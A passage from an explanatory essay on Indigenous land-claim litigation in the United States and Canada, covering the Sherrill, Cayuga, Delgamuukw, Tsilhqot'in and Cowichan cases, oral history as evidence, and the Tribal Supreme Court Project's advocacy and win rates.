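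The lower courts dismissed the suit because disputes over the possession of land normally belong in state courts. In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the Oneida's right to their land came from federal law, so the tribe could ask a federal court to enforce it, even in one of the original thirteen states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine cited the ruling to establish its own power to hear the Passamaquoddy case.

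The rent case returned to the Supreme Court in 1985, and this time the vote was five to four. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that a tribe could sue for damages over an illegal sale, and that no time limit barred a claim about events 175 years old. The damages were less than $17,000 before interest, but the same rule could apply to the whole claim. Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, wanted to dismiss the case for laches, an old rule that lets a judge reject a claim if the plaintiff's unreasonable delay harmed the other side. The majority did not rule on laches because the counties had not pursued it on appeal.

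### *City of Sherrill* and settled expectations

Talks with New York dragged on without result. Meanwhile, the Oneida opened a casino, and in 1997 and 1998 they used the profits to buy back some parcels of their old reservation in the small city of Sherrill, paying willing sellers the market price. Then they refused to pay property tax. They argued that they now had both the modern title and the older tribal one, so the land was under their own government again, and that a city cannot tax a sovereign tribe on its reservation.

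In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005) the Supreme Court voted eight to one to reject the Oneida's claim to govern the land. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the claim came too late, though she did not say that the 1795 sale was legal. New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, its population was more than 99 percent non-Indian, and the Oneida had not tried to regain their authority until recently. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Sherrill, N.Y., City of v. Oneida Indian Nation of N.Y* (2005) summarizes the Court's main concern as "settled expectations," meaning that residents had long bought homes and elected councils on the assumption that the state was in charge. Ginsburg also worried that zoning and tax rules would change from one lot to the next. She wrote that the Oneida could not revive "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold," and pointed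 them to a procedure by which the Interior Department can take land into trust for a tribe after considering the effect on local governments.

The ruling has some force. People who bought houses in Sherrill in the 1990s had done nothing wrong, and a change of government would have affected them. But the Oneida wanted to keep the city from taxing parcels they had bought, not to evict anyone or govern other people's property. Stevens, who in 1985 had wanted to throw out the Oneida claim as too old, was the only dissenter this time. He thought it was odd to apply a rule about late lawsuits to a tribe that was defending itself against a tax.

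It is also unclear how much earlier the Oneida could have acted. Until 1974 federal courts would not hear this kind of claim, and for much of the nineteenth century the federal government, their legal guardian, was helping to push them out of New York. The expectations had time to settle partly because no court would hear the tribe's claim.

The Oneida used the procedure Ginsburg recommended, and the Interior Department agreed in 2008 to take about 13,000 acres into trust. In 2013 the Oneida reached a settlement with New York that gave them exclusive casino rights in the region in return for a share of their slot-machine revenue.

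### The Cayuga judgment

Because Ginsburg had written that the Court was not disturbing its 1985 decision on damages, the Cayuga, another New York tribe, had reason to think their own case was safe. They had sued in 1980, after the U.S. House of Representatives voted down a settlement that would have given them about 5,500 acres and $8 million. Their claim covered about 64,000 acres that the state had bought in 1795 and 1807. The judge refused to evict the residents. A jury set damages at $36.9 million in 2000, and the judge added $211 million in interest, bringing the total to about $248 million.

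In June 2005, three months after *Sherrill*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the whole award. It held that laches barred the Cayuga claim because the claim was essentially one to possess the land, and such claims inherently "disrupt" settled expectations. The majority reasoned that without a right to possession, there had been no trespass to pay damages for. Judge Hall agreed that the Cayuga could not have the land back but would have let them keep a claim for money.

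Her position seems stronger, because a payment from the state treasury does not threaten anyone's house or move a town boundary, the harms Ginsburg had described. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

The same reasoning then ended the original Oneida claim. In 2010 the appeals court dismissed it, including the request for damages, even though the United States had joined the suit on the tribe's side. The Maine tribes had worked hard to get the federal government as a plaintiff, largely because delay would not count against it, but in New York delay did count against it. The Oneida Indian Nation of New York asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it contradicted the 1985 ruling, and in 2011 the justices refused.

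The prospect that a tribe might own whole towns frightened Maine officials into negotiating, but New York judges treated it as grounds for dismissal. Several eastern tribes, including the Narragansett of Rhode Island and the Mashantucket Pequot of Connecticut, settled their claims while it was still unclear how courts would rule. After 2005, landowners and bond lawyers in New York had much less to fear from old land claims, so tribes that had not settled had much less bargaining power.

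### Williams's criticism and the Onondaga petition

Some critics think the problem is older than *Sherrill*. Robert A. Williams Jr., a law professor at the University of Arizona and a member of the Lumbee Tribe, argued in *Like a Loaded Weapon* (2005) that the Supreme Court still decides Indian cases with colonial doctrine. The justices rarely repeat the nineteenth-century language about savages, he pointed out, but they still cite the opinions that contain it and the rules that followed from it. The main example is the doctrine of discovery, on which Marshall based *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. Williams wanted tribes' lawyers to confront the racism in these precedents openly and to ask judges to consider the rights international law now recognizes for Indigenous peoples.

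*Sherrill* partly supports Williams's argument, since its first footnote cites the doctrine of discovery as the source of the states' and the federal government's title. But the outcome did not really depend on that footnote. Ginsburg's stated reasons were delay and settled expectations, and a court could apply both without any theory about Indians. Williams's critique fits better when applied to how those expectations arose, because New York's titles in the area began with purchases that ignored federal law.

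His argument could also undermine the legal basis for the tribes' victories. The Nonintercourse Act contains much the same restriction on land sales that Marshall drew from discovery. Tureen used this colonial restriction on whom tribes could sell to as grounds for arguing that they still owned land in Maine. If the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine of discovery entirely, claims like that one would need another basis.

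In March 2005, a few weeks before the *Sherrill* decision, the Onondaga sued over about 2.5 million acres of central New York, including the city of Syracuse. They asked only for a declaration that the state had taken the land illegally, not for money or evictions, and hoped to use it to press for the cleanup of polluted places such as Onondaga Lake. The courts dismissed the suit on the grounds that even a declaration would upset settled expectations, and in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. The Onondaga have since taken their case outside the United States.

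In 2014 the Onondaga petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States. They argued that the United States had violated their rights to property and to a judicial remedy, because its courts now rejected land claims like theirs however little they asked for. In 2023 the Commission agreed to consider the merits. It can only make recommendations, and the United States rejected its 2002 finding that the government had violated the rights of Mary and Carrie Dann, two Western Shoshone sisters in a dispute over grazing land in Nevada. The Onondaga did regain about 1,000 acres south of Syracuse in 2024, but through a pollution settlement with the company Honeywell.

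## Oral history as evidence in Canadian land cases

American courts have been largely closed to old land claims since 2005. Canadian courts were more hostile at first but have become more open. Most of the important cases come from British Columbia, where the Crown (the federal and provincial governments) signed treaties for only a small part of the land. Unlike the tribes of western Washington, most peoples there had no treaty promises to enforce. They had to prove who had lived where before any government kept records, and much of their evidence was in histories they had memorized and passed down orally for generations.

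### The ban on paying for a claim

In the 1920s the Allied Tribes of British Columbia, a coalition of First Nations (the usual Canadian term for most Indigenous peoples), asked Parliament to let the courts decide whether they still had title to their land. In 1927 a parliamentary committee rejected the claim, and Parliament amended the Indian Act to discourage others like it. For the next 24 years, anyone who collected money from an Indian to pursue a claim, without the written consent of the Superintendent General of Indian Affairs, risked a fine of up to $200 or two months in jail.

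The government said it was protecting Indians from lawyers and agitators who took their money for hopeless cases. But under the rule, as under the American controls on tribes' lawyers, permission had to come from an official whose own department the claimants were complaining about. The Allied Tribes soon fell apart. No people in British Columbia got a title claim to trial before Parliament dropped the ban in 1951, though nobody can count the lawsuits it prevented. The Cowichan petitioned over their land in 1909 and won a title case in 2025.

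### The Nisga'a lose and win

The Nisga'a, from the Nass River valley near Alaska, had sent their own petition to London in 1913. In 1967 Frank Calder, a Nisga'a chief and provincial politician, and other elders sued British Columbia. They asked for a declaration that nobody had ever lawfully ended their title to their land. They lost at trial and on appeal, where the province's chief justice described their ancestors as "a very primitive people with few of the institutions of civilized society." Indigenous Foundations' *Calder Case* points out that going on to the Supreme Court of Canada was risky, since a loss there would bind every First Nation in the country.

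The Nisga'a lost in January 1973, but six of the seven judges agreed that title could come from long occupation, without a grant from the Crown. Justice Judson wrote that when settlers arrived the Indians were already there, "organized in societies and occupying the land as their forefathers had done for centuries." Three of the six thought the colony's land laws had ended Nisga'a title before British Columbia joined Canada in 1871, and the other three thought that only a clear act could end it. The seventh judge, Justice Pigeon, decided the case by ruling that nobody could sue the province without its permission.

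Pierre Trudeau's government had dismissed aboriginal title four years before the Calder ruling. A few months after the ruling, the government announced that it would negotiate claims to land that no treaty covered. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Calder Case* calls the lawsuit the foundation of the Nisga'a Treaty, which took effect in 2000 and gave the Nisga'a self-government and about 2,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of what they had claimed.

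After judges recognized aboriginal rights, Indigenous organizations lobbied in Ottawa and London to protect them while Canada was rewriting its constitution. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, "recognized and affirmed" existing aboriginal and treaty rights. Since then, governments in Canada have been able to restrict those rights only if they can justify it in court. American tribes have no comparable protection against Congress.

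### Songs in a courtroom

In 1984 hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en, neighboring peoples in northwestern British Columbia, claimed 58,000 square kilometres, an area almost twice the size of Belgium. The case became known as *Delgamuukw*, after the title of one of the chiefs. To prove that they owned and governed the land, the chiefs decided to present their own histories rather than rely mainly on anthropologists.

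The Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en are both organized into Houses, extended families with their own chiefs and territories. One chief told the court in his opening statement that "the ownership of territory is a marriage of the Chief and the land." A Gitxsan House has an *adaawk*, a formal account of its ancestors, migrations and land. A Wet'suwet'en chief has a *kungax*, a song or performance that ties the chief to a place. A House recounts its history at a feast, which is also a way of testing the evidence, because chiefs from other Houses who know the territory are there and can object if a name or boundary is wrong.

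This fitted badly with the rule against hearsay. A witness normally cannot repeat what someone else said as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the original speaker. Everyone who had seen the territory before colonization was long dead. Chief Justice Allan McEachern, the trial judge, ruled in 1987 that he would hear the histories anyway, but he was uncomfortable with them. When the elder Mary Johnson was about to sing a song that belonged to her *adaawk*, he protested to her lawyer that he had a tin ear and that singing would do no good, but she sang it anyway.

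After a 374-day trial, McEachern rejected the claim in 1991. He used Thomas Hobbes's words to describe life before contact as "nasty, brutish and short," and held that the colony had ended any aboriginal title before 1871. He believed the Indigenous witnesses were honest but thought they were often recounting "matters of faith which have become fact to them." So he gave their histories almost no weight unless other evidence confirmed them, and he relied heavily on documents such as the records of a fur trader from the 1820s.

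Some of his caution was reasonable, because an *adaawk* can include supernatural events and the claimants had an interest in the outcome. But he also discounted the chiefs' evidence about boundaries because it was known mainly within their own communities. Few outsiders could have known which family hunted in which valley in 1800, so few peoples, if any, could have met that standard.

McEachern was hard to satisfy even when physical evidence seemed to support an oral history. A Gitxsan history tells of a giant grizzly that came out of the water near Seeley Lake and tore through the forest. Scientists working for the plaintiffs dated a large landslide there to about 3,500 years ago, which suggested that people had seen it and remembered it, but McEachern doubted the connection.

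### Equal footing and the test for title

The chiefs appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in December 1997. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer did not defer to McEachern's findings of fact, because he thought they rested on an error of law. He reasoned that judges who rejected oral histories for not being like documents would undervalue them in every case. EBSCO's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* quotes his conclusion that courts must adapt the rules so that oral histories are "placed on an equal footing" with the written evidence courts are used to.

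Lamer also set out what a people must prove to establish title:

1. It occupied the land when the Crown asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia means 1846, the year Britain and the United States agreed on their border.
2. If it relies on its present occupation as evidence, that occupation is continuous with its occupation before 1846.
3. Its occupation in 1846 was exclusive, meaning that it could keep others out or decide who came in.

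A people that proves title can use the land for modern as well as traditional purposes, and owns the minerals beneath it. But it holds the land collectively, can sell it only to the Crown (a rule close to Marshall's in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*), and cannot use it in a way that would destroy the people's connection to it, for instance by strip-mining a hunting ground. Governments can override title for a compelling purpose, but they must consult the owners and normally pay them. Lamer's list of possible purposes included forestry, mining, hydroelectric power and the settlement of newcomers, which covers most of the reasons governments wanted the land.

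The chiefs did not get their land. The court ordered a new trial, partly over the oral histories and partly because the chiefs had changed their claim. At trial, 51 chiefs had claimed separate territories for their Houses, along with the right to govern them. On appeal they asked instead for aboriginal title and self-government on behalf of two nations. Lamer thought the governments had not had a fair chance to answer the new claim, and he declined to rule on self-government. He urged the parties to negotiate, adding, "Let us face it, we are all here to stay." The second trial never took place, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia [1997] 3 SCR 1010*.

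Later judges limited the new approach. In *Mitchell* (2001) the Supreme Court warned against straining oral evidence to prove more than it reasonably could. Alexi's *What is the current state of the law on historical evidence* quotes a 2010 decision in which the Manitoba Court of Appeal held that the special rules apply mainly to oral evidence and do not help a claimant whose case rests entirely on documents.

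### The first declaration of title

The Tsilhqot'in, who live on a high plateau in the interior of British Columbia, were the first to win a declaration of Aboriginal title. In the 1980s the province licensed a company to log land where they hunted and trapped. They blockaded a bridge in 1992 and also went to court. They could not afford the trial, which lasted 339 days. Canada had once punished people who raised money for land claims, but judges now ordered the federal and provincial governments to pay much of the cost in advance, a remedy that the Supreme Court of Canada had approved in 2003.

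Justice David Vickers heard part of the Tsilhqot'in case in the Nemiah Valley, in Tsilhqot'in territory, and weighed elders' accounts along with archaeology and written records. In 2007 he concluded that the Tsilhqot'in had proved title to part of the area, but he refused to declare it because of how they had framed their claim. In 2012 British Columbia's appeal court took the narrower view that a people who moved with the seasons could have title only to places they had used intensively, such as village sites and fishing rocks.

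Only about 400 Tsilhqot'in lived in the area in 1846, so the narrower test would have left them with scattered small sites. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected that test. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that judges should consider how many people the land could support and how they lived. A small group might occupy a large area of poor land by hunting over it regularly and driving off or controlling outsiders. The court declared title to about 1,750 square kilometres. It excused a flaw in the pleadings, although a similar flaw had kept the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en from getting a ruling on their claim in 1997.

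Governments now need the Tsilhqot'in's consent to use that land, or a justification that courts would accept. The court did not decide what happens to people who have bought land from the Crown, because the Tsilhqot'in had left privately owned land out of their claim.

### The Cowichan village

The Cowichan reached that question in 2025. Their main home is on Vancouver Island, but they also had a village called Tl'uqtinus on the south arm of the Fraser River, in what is now the Vancouver suburb of Richmond, where they fished for salmon in summer. The trial took 513 days. Khan (2025), in *Cowichan Nation descendants successful in land claims in ‘longest trial’ in Canada*, reported that one of the Cowichan's law firms had worked on the case for more than ten years.

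Hickling's *The Cowichan Decision Explained* identifies the two most important findings in Justice Barbara Young's 863-page judgment: the Cowichan had a village of 108 longhouses on the site and were the only people to occupy it, and they lost it through fraud. Governor James Douglas had ordered officials to reserve Indian settlements for their inhabitants. Richard Moody, the official in charge of the colony's land, knew where the village was because he had been responsible for a survey that marked it. He secretly bought part of the site through an agent, and other officials bought more.

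Oral history helped to prove the first finding, but so did other evidence. Explorers, fur traders and colonial officials had repeatedly mentioned the village, and the Crown's own expert admitted a mistake under cross-examination. The Musqueam and Tsawwassen, two neighboring First Nations, opposed the claim and had histories of their own. Even when oral history is on an equal footing with documents, a judge must still decide which of two peoples' histories to believe, and documents probably made that choice easier. It is still unclear how a court would rule on a title claim supported only by oral evidence.

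The Cowichan won title to about 300 hectares, roughly 40 percent of what they had claimed. The area contains about 150 lots. The federal government, the port authority and the city own some of them, and companies and individuals own the rest in fee simple, the ordinary form of private ownership. OKT's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) notes that no Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title over such land before.

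Young reasoned that the province never had the power to end aboriginal title, so selling the land did not end it. The province's Land Title Act makes a registered owner's title almost impossible to challenge, but a provincial statute cannot override a right that the constitution protects. She held that aboriginal title and registered title can exist on the same land, and that the Crown, which created the conflict, has a duty to resolve it by negotiating with the Cowichan in good faith.

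The Cowichan challenged most of the federal and city titles but did not ask the judge to cancel any private owner's title. She declared the challenged titles invalid but suspended that part of the order for 18 months. She also refused to let the governments rely on the long delay, because they could not breach a duty and then benefit from the time that had passed. American courts took nearly the opposite approach in *Sherrill* and the Cayuga case.

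Hickling argues that the decision depends on its unusual facts and does not threaten private property across the province. He is right about the fraud, but the reasoning about title applies more widely. Most of British Columbia has no treaty, and Young's account of the Land Title Act does not depend on what Moody did. Daily Hive's *Landmark court ruling awards First Nation title* quotes her as writing that the private titles are "valid and remain so for the time being." According to *All Roads Lead to the Crown* (Ambers and Weston, 2026), she also wrote that where two titles conflict, the exercise of one must give way to the other. The judgment leaves the choice between them to negotiation or a later case.

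### The appeal and the new government

All the parties have appealed, including the Cowichan. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records that Ottawa is challenging four of the judge's six findings. The Musqueam say the village is in their territory. Their chief, Wayne Sparrow, promised in a statement reported by The Canadian Press (2025) that they would not be "coming for anyone's private property" if they won. British Columbia and the Cowichan announced in March 2026 that they had begun negotiating while their appeals continued.

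Montrose Properties, the largest private landowner in the area with about 120 hectares of industrial land, tried to reopen the trial, arguing that it should have been included. Young called this an "abuse of process" (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long*). She found that the company had known of the claim since at least 2016, according to the law firm BLG (2026). She also worried that other landowners would follow. BLG expected the appeal to be heard in 2027 at the earliest. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada passed up an earlier chance to settle the issue by declining to hear a New Brunswick case about the Wolastoqey and privately owned land.

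Meanwhile, provincial politics have turned against First Nations. The British Columbia Conservatives took office after the October 2026 election, and the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, plans to repeal a 2019 law that commits the province to following the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Joveski (2026) reported on December 3, in *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*, that the attorney general had asked the Supreme Court to postpone a related appeal about mining claims until after the spring 2027 session, because the repeal would make most of it pointless. Grand Chief Stewart Phillip of the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs has warned of legal battles.

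Repealing DRIPA would not undo the Cowichan decision, which is based on the constitution. Marion Brown, a Gitxaała writer, points out in *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC* (2026) that courts had recognized title since *Calder*, long before DRIPA existed. But a provincial government can still negotiate slowly or badly, and the Cowichan need its cooperation to get much practical use from their title on private land.

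### Coulthard's objection

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political scientist, thinks the problem begins before anyone reaches court. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), he argued that when a colonized people asks the state for recognition, the state decides what to recognize and on what terms, and needs no recognition in return. He took this argument from Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist who wrote about French colonial rule. Over time, Coulthard argued, people learn to describe themselves in whatever terms succeed, and some come to accept those terms as their own.

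Coulthard's main example was the Dene of the Northwest Territories. In 1975 they declared themselves a nation and demanded political control of their homeland and an economy based on their own obligations to the land. The federal government would deal with them only as claimants under the policy it had adopted after *Calder*, which offered land ownership and money in exchange for giving up broader rights. By the early 1990s the common Dene claim had broken up into regional deals of that kind. In his view, the struggle had shifted from how to live with the land to who owned it.

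*Delgamuukw* is good evidence for his argument. The chiefs went to court claiming that their Houses owned and governed their territories under their own laws. They left the Supreme Court with a definition of title written by judges, which dated their title from an agreement between Britain and the United States. In a 2005 article, Val Napoleon, a legal scholar and adopted member of a Gitxsan House, made the related criticism that an *adaawk* is part of a working legal system, and that a court misses this when it treats one as a piece of historical evidence. The exclusivity requirement also rewards a people for showing that it kept its neighbors out. The Cowichan, Musqueam and Tsawwassen ended up on opposite sides of a trial about a river they had all fished.

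Lawyers who bring these cases see the same decisions differently. In *The Delgamuukw Decision*, Louise Mandell, who has represented First Nations in British Columbia for decades, called the ruling a victory because it required governments to respect aboriginal law and oral history as well as title. Litigators also point out that the state controls the land whether or not anyone sues. Logging companies already had their licences when the Tsilhqot'in went to court, and a blockade alone might have delayed them for only a season or two. The law also changed. A judge complained about a song in 1987, but later judges were legally bound to take such evidence seriously.

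The litigators have the stronger argument about land. Coulthard asked people to use the courts more cautiously, not to abandon them entirely. His claim about self-government is also hard to rebut, because judges have mostly avoided the subject. His psychological claim is the weakest, because the Wet'suwet'en chiefs do not seem to have come to see themselves as the court did, even after thirteen years of litigation.

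When Coastal GasLink planned a gas pipeline through Wet'suwet'en territory, several elected band councils approved it, but the hereditary chiefs refused, saying that the land belonged to their Houses. In 2019 a judge granted the company an injunction, reasoning that Wet'suwet'en law had no force in Canadian courts until a treaty, statute or declaration of title recognized it. The trial that might have produced such a declaration had never happened. Police arrested people on the territory, and supporters blocked railways across Canada in early 2020. That May the federal and British Columbia governments signed a memorandum accepting that the Houses hold Wet'suwet'en title, as the chiefs had said in 1984, but the company still finished the pipeline.

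## The Tribal Supreme Court Project

In the 1990s, while Canadian judges were becoming more open to Indigenous claims, the United States Supreme Court was turning against tribes. David Getches, the first director of the Native American Rights Fund, had become a law professor, and in 2001 he published a study of the Court's record. Tribal interests had won 58 percent of their cases between 1969 and 1986. After William Rehnquist became Chief Justice in 1986, the figure fell to 23 percent, which tribes' advocates usually round to a loss rate of 80 percent. Getches found that even convicted criminals did better, winning 36 percent of the time, according to Berger (2017), in *Hope for Indian Tribes in the U.S. Supreme Court?*

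Two defeats in 2001 alarmed tribal leaders most, because both limited tribes' power over outsiders on their own reservations. In *Atkinson Trading Co. v. Shirley*, the justices ruled that the Navajo Nation could not tax guests at a non-Indian hotel on private land inside the reservation. In *Nevada v. Hicks*, they ruled that a tribal court could not hear a member's lawsuit against state game wardens who had searched his home. Both rules applied to every tribe, though only one tribe was a party to each case.

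The Fund and the National Congress of American Indians invited tribal leaders to a Washington hotel to discuss what to do. The meeting was on September 11, 2001, and terrorists attacked the Pentagon and the World Trade Center within an hour of its start. Many of the 200 or so participants stayed, partly because they could not travel. Riyaz Kanji, a lawyer who had clerked at the Supreme Court, told them that the states had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s by setting up a joint center to improve their advocacy before the Court. He suggested that tribes do the same. In November the National Congress asked the Fund to run a joint project, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *25th Anniversary Report* (2026).

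A single tribe might reach the Supreme Court once in a generation, with a lawyer who had never argued there. The Tribal Supreme Court Project was meant to give every tribe the experience of a litigant who appears there often. The tribes borrowed this method from the states, which were often their opponents.

### Staying away from the justices

The Supreme Court chooses its cases. A party that loses in a lower court can petition for review, and the justices accept about 4 percent of petitions from parties who pay the filing fee. Matthew Fletcher, a law professor, studied petitions from the late 1980s and early 1990s, along with the memos in which the justices' clerks summarized them. The Court took 1 of 93 petitions from tribal interests and 14 of 37 from state and local governments opposing tribal interests. Clerks tended to dismiss tribal petitions as "factbound and splitless," meaning that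 they depended on the facts of one dispute and raised no question on which lower courts disagreed. They often described similar petitions from states as nationally important.

A tribe that won in a lower court therefore risked losing if the Supreme Court took the case. The Project put much of its early effort into the brief in opposition, in which the winner explains why the Court should not hear the case. It also discouraged other tribes from filing supporting briefs at that stage, since a large number of them makes the case look important.

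When a tribe lost a case, the Project helped it decide whether to appeal to the Supreme Court. Accepting a bad ruling in one region was often safer than risking a bad rule for the whole country. In *Indians try to keep cases away from high court* (Coyle, 2010), Richard Guest, who led the Project at the time, said, "We view this Court as not favorable on our issues."

Galanter's insurance company accepts some losses to protect itself, but a tribe that does not appeal bears the loss to protect other tribes. The Project can only advise the tribe.

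Since 2001 the Tribal Supreme Court Project has tracked 550 cases, about 23 a term (the Court's working year, which begins in October). The justices heard and decided 36 of them. More than 300 volunteers, mostly lawyers and professors, help with research, strategy and briefs. The staff send them a summary of every oral argument and decision within 24 hours. The Project also runs moot courts, in which lawyers rehearse an argument in front of colleagues playing the justices.

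### Coordinating the briefs

Tribes had filed amicus briefs for decades, but many of the briefs repeated each other, so the Project assigns each one a subject. It usually aims for one national brief that many tribes sign, and adds others only if they contain something new, such as a historian's evidence or the experience of tribal judges. The number of briefs supporting the tribal side has ranged from one to 23 per case.

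*United States v. Lara* (2004) was an early success. Billy Jo Lara, a citizen of the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa, lived on the Spirit Lake Sioux reservation until that tribe banished him for abusing his wife. He refused to leave and hit a federal officer. After he pleaded guilty in tribal court, federal prosecutors charged him for the same assault. Lara argued that this was double jeopardy, as Anthony Wheeler had in 1978.

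His argument was better than Wheeler's because he belonged to a different tribe from the one that prosecuted him. In 1990 the Supreme Court had ruled that tribes could not prosecute Indians from other tribes. Congress responded with a law affirming that they could. The question in his case was whether that law delegated federal power to tribes or only lifted a restriction on their own power.

The Project's volunteers held dozens of conference calls and settled on two briefs. One, for the National Congress, explained why the power was inherent. The other, for 18 tribes, described life on reservations where people from many tribes live together. The Project also persuaded eight states with large Indian populations to support the same side. The Court ruled seven to two that the power was the tribe's own, and it cited the 18 tribes' brief on Lara's place in the Spirit Lake community. The citation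 is better evidence of influence than the win alone, though it does not prove that the brief changed any justice's vote.

The Project has had less effect on who argues the cases. Thirteen Native attorneys have argued before the Supreme Court since the 1970s, but none since 2001. Tribes now often hire specialists such as Paul Clement, a former solicitor general (the federal government's lawyer at the Court) who has argued there more than 100 times. That is sensible for a tribe with one chance, but it keeps Native lawyers from getting the experience that would lead tribes to hire them. The Project now plans to train more Native lawyers, partly through the New Mexico summer program.

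### Counting wins

The Project's 2026 report puts the tribes' success rate at 50 percent for the 2001 to 2004 terms. Tribes then won no cases through the 2010 term. For the 2015 to 2024 terms, the Project counts 14 wins and 6 losses, a success rate of 70 percent.

That figure is a little high. One of the 14 wins, *Michigan v. Bay Mills Indian Community*, dates from 2014, before the ten terms began. Another, *Dollar General v. Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians* (2016), was a four-to-four tie after Justice Antonin Scalia's death. The tie left in place a ruling that a tribal court could hear a claim that a store manager had sexually assaulted a teenager, but it set no precedent. Excluding *Bay Mills* and counting the tie as a loss gives tribes 12 wins and 7 losses, or 63 percent. This is still far better than before, and close to their record before 1987.

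Several scholars have made their own counts. Fletcher published a case-by-case list, *Supreme Court Outcomes*, on his blog, Turtle Talk. Berger updated Getches's study, and another law professor, Alex Tallchief Skibine, covered thirty years of decisions.

| Count | Period | Wins | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getches | 1969–1986 | – | – | 58% |
| Getches | 1986–2000 | – | – | 23% |
| Fletcher, on Turtle Talk | 1959–1987 | 49 | 82 | 60% |
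| Fletcher, on Turtle Talk | 1987–2005 | 12 | 48 | 25% |
| Berger | 1990–2015 | 11.5 | 49 | 23.5% |
| Skibine | 1987–2017 | 18.5 | 66 | 28% |
| Tribal Supreme Court Project | 2015–2024 terms | 14 | 20 | 70% |

The counts agree that tribes won most of their cases before about 1987 and about a quarter of them over the next 25 years. Most of the smaller differences come from definitions. Skibine, in *The Supreme Court's last 30 years of Federal Indian Law*, treated the *Dollar General* tie as a win, while Fletcher treated ties as losses. Skibine also counted two important victories from early 1987 in the later period, while Fletcher counted them in the earlier one. Moving those two cases to the earlier period and counting the tie as a loss would lower Skibine's rate from 28 percent to about 24.

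Win rates from small samples depend even more on how cases are counted. For the first four terms, the Native American Rights Fund's *Tribal Supreme Court Project Ten Year Report* (2011) lists 4 wins, 3 losses and 2 draws, a win rate of 57 percent without the draws and 44 percent with them. Two of the four wins came from a single opinion that decided two petitions about the same Cherokee funding dispute. Fletcher counted that opinion once, and his list for the same years has 3 wins and 4 losses.

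Some cases are also hard to classify as wins or losses. Fletcher marked *Wheeler* as a loss, presumably because the Navajo defendant lost, but he marked *Lara* as a win. The Project also counts *Denezpi v. United States* (2022) as a win, although a Navajo man lost his double jeopardy claim. The Project judges a case by whether the tribe's government benefited, which is reasonable for an organization that defends tribal sovereignty, but a Native defendant facing a second trial might count the same ruling as a loss.

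### Better lawyers, different cases or different judges

The Project suggests that its work deserves some credit for the improvement, but its early record makes this hard to establish. Tribes lost all seven cases in the 2005 to 2010 terms, and the Fund wrote in 2011 that the Project had not changed its approach. In 2017 Berger judged that the Project had provided high-quality advocacy but had "not obviously improved success rates."

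A win rate misses some of what good lawyers accomplish. The Fund believes the Project limited the damage in *Plains Commerce Bank* (2008), a five-to-four loss over tribal courts' power. It also argues that advocates have to educate judges over many years, and has encouraged judges to visit reservations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor toured New Mexico pueblos in 2011 and said Indian law was one of her priorities. Berger also thought some newer justices knew more about tribes than their predecessors had, and gave the advocates part of the credit.

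Case selection could also explain some of the change. The Court decided 41 Indian law cases in the 1981 to 1990 terms, 28 in the next ten and 16 in the ten after that. The justices mostly take cases to reverse the lower court, and in all seven tribal losses between 2005 and 2010, tribes had won in the lower court. Christensen's *Predicting Supreme Court Behavior in Indian Law Cases* used a statistical model of decisions up to 2020 and found that tribes were more likely to win when they brought the appeal. If tribes bring more of the appeals, their success rate should rise even with the same lawyers and judges.

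Among cases that the Court took against the tribes' wishes, tribes won 4 of 13 in the Project's first 15 years and 6 of 10 in the ten terms since 2015. So selection is probably not the whole explanation, although the two periods overlap slightly and the kinds of dispute differ.

The third possibility is the judges, particularly Justice Neil Gorsuch, who replaced Scalia in 2017 after a decade on the federal appeals court for several western states. According to *Supreme Court nominee fares well in review of Indian law record* (2017), the Fund identified 28 significant Indian law cases from that decade, and tribal interests won 16 of them.

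Gorsuch has since taken part in 14 of the Supreme Court cases that the Project counts. Tribes won ten, and he was in the majority in eight of those. He wrote a dissent in each of the four losses. Five of the wins were 5–4 decisions with him in the majority. If a justice who opposed the tribes in all five had held his seat, the record would be 5 wins and 9 losses.

But Gorsuch's vote mattered only because four other justices were already voting for the tribes, which was new. Most of the seven losses between 2005 and 2010 were by wide margins such as nine to zero and eight to one, and Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in only one of them. He sided with tribes in 19 of 48 cases over his career and "seems to have gone with the flow," according to Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer's Indian Law Record (1994 to Now)* (2022). Yet in the closest cases after 2017 he voted with Gorsuch for the tribes. Better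 briefs or newer colleagues may have persuaded him, or he may have found the later cases stronger.

These explanations are impossible to separate in the data because, at about the same time, new justices arrived, the Project's lawyers gained experience, and more cases depended on treaties and reservation boundaries, where tribes' arguments are strong. With 19 decisions in ten terms, a single case also moves the success rate by about five percentage points. Still, the change of judges probably explains more than the briefs do, because the Project used much the same methods when tribes were losing every case.

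### *McGirt v. Oklahoma*

The most important of the five-to-four wins came in the case of Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen whom Oklahoma courts had convicted of three sexual offenses within the historic boundaries of the Creek reservation. Under the law Congress passed after *Crow Dog*, only the federal government could try an Indian for such crimes on a reservation. McGirt argued that the reservation still existed, so the state had no power to try him.

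He relied on a series of treaties. The United States had forced the Creek out of Georgia and Alabama in the 1830s and promised them a "permanent home" in the West. In 1856 it promised that they could govern themselves and that no state or territory would ever include their land. After the Civil War the Creek had to give up about half of this land, but the United States agreed that the rest would be "forever set apart" for them.

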